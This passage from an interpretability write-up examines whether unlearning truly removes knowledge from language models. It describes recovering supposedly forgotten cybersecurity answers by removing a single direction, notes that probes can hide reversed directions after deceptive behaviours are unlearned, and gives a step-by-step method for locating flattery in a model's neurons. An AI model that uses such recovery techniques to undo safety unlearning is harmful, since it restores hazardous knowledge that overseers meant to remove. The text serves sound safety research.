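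In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. This doesn't quite prove that the unlearned models still had the knowledge, because the restored neurons may have brought it back from the original model. A second experiment avoids this problem. After unlearning with K-FADE or CUT, questions about cybersecurity shifted the model's internal state in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must still have had much of this knowledge.

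Other researchers have found similar signs of suppression. In 2024, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then tested the models on other facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding steering vectors, computed from the difference between a model's states before and after unlearning, recovered part of the forgotten material. The vectors came from English text but also worked in other languages, particularly Chinese.

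An ordinary probe may not reveal the suppression. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), new probes could still distinguish two contrasting kinds of prompt with 93–99% accuracy after unlearning. At layer 8 of the QwQ model, the direction separating them had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original. But at layer 56, the average projection of one kind of prompt onto the original direction changed from +176 to −171. A new probe learns the reversed direction, so its accuracy stays high. To see the reversal, researchers need to measure the states along the original model's direction.

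A stronger output also doesn't always mean that knowledge has been recovered. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of small networks, requires a recovered detector to distinguish inputs that contain the concept from inputs that don't. Restoring a saved bias passed this test in one group of networks, but taking the absolute value of the suppressed score failed because it also gave false alarms. The multiple-choice results meet a similar standard, since the right answer has to score higher than three wrong ones.

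Removing knowledge may still be possible. Nine of the 23 models didn't put the right answers first on most questions, although the knowledge could just be better hidden. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more targeted method called PISCES, which splits MLP weight vectors into features and removes those related to a concept. It reduced accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7% and was up to 38% more robust than leading methods, but its edits still need the same tests.

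### A search for one concept, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to find where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes the concept of flattery. The model's base version and automated descriptions of its neurons are public. The researcher starts by recording activations, because they need a concept direction to know which weights to examine.

1. Write matched texts that differ in flattery, such as flattering and honest reviews of the same poem, and record the stream, the attention outputs and the MLP writes. If the subtraction check fails, fix the hooks before interpreting anything.

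2. Compute a direction from each half of the texts. If the two have a cosine similarity well below 0.9, collect more texts. If the direction also separates sincere praise from sincere criticism, it is probably tracking positive language, so add sincere praise to the comparison set.

3. Calculate how much each layer contributes to the final direction. A large contribution from the embedding means the texts differ too much in vocabulary and need rewriting. If attention supplies most of the difference, study the attention heads before splitting up any MLP layers.

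4. Split the writes of the leading MLP layers into neurons. If a few dozen neurons supply most of a layer's contribution, read them individually. If it takes thousands, work with the whole direction or try transcoder features.

5. Describe each leading neuron using both its activating texts and the J-lens words for what it writes, with the sign of its activation included. If the descriptions differ, check whether they make sense together, as with "trade war". If neither has anything to do with flattery, the neuron may be writing something that often accompanies it, such as enthusiasm. In that case, return to step 2 with texts that are equally enthusiastic.

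6. Search the weights for neurons that the texts missed by comparing all 459,000 or so output vectors with the direction. Among that many random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07, positive or negative, so weaker matches mean little. For strong matches that were inactive in the recordings, write new prompts based on their descriptions. If these prompts activate the neurons and the model's replies contain flattery, add similar texts to the dataset and repeat the search.

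7. Remove the concept from the selected writes, and use random directions as a control. If the replies are just as flattering as before, remove the concept from the embedding and the whole stream as well. If that has no effect either, the model may represent flattery without using it in these replies, or use it in a form that the direction doesn't capture. Test other kinds of prompt before looking for where the behaviour came from.

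8. Copy the weights of the important neurons from the instruction-tuned model into the base model. If the base model becomes more flattering, fine-tuning probably changed these neurons in a way that matters. If copying their activations works but copying their weights doesn't, look for the source in earlier layers, or copy several neurons together in case they depend on each other. If the base model was already just as flattering, the behaviour probably came from pretraining, and comparing the two models won't help to find its source.
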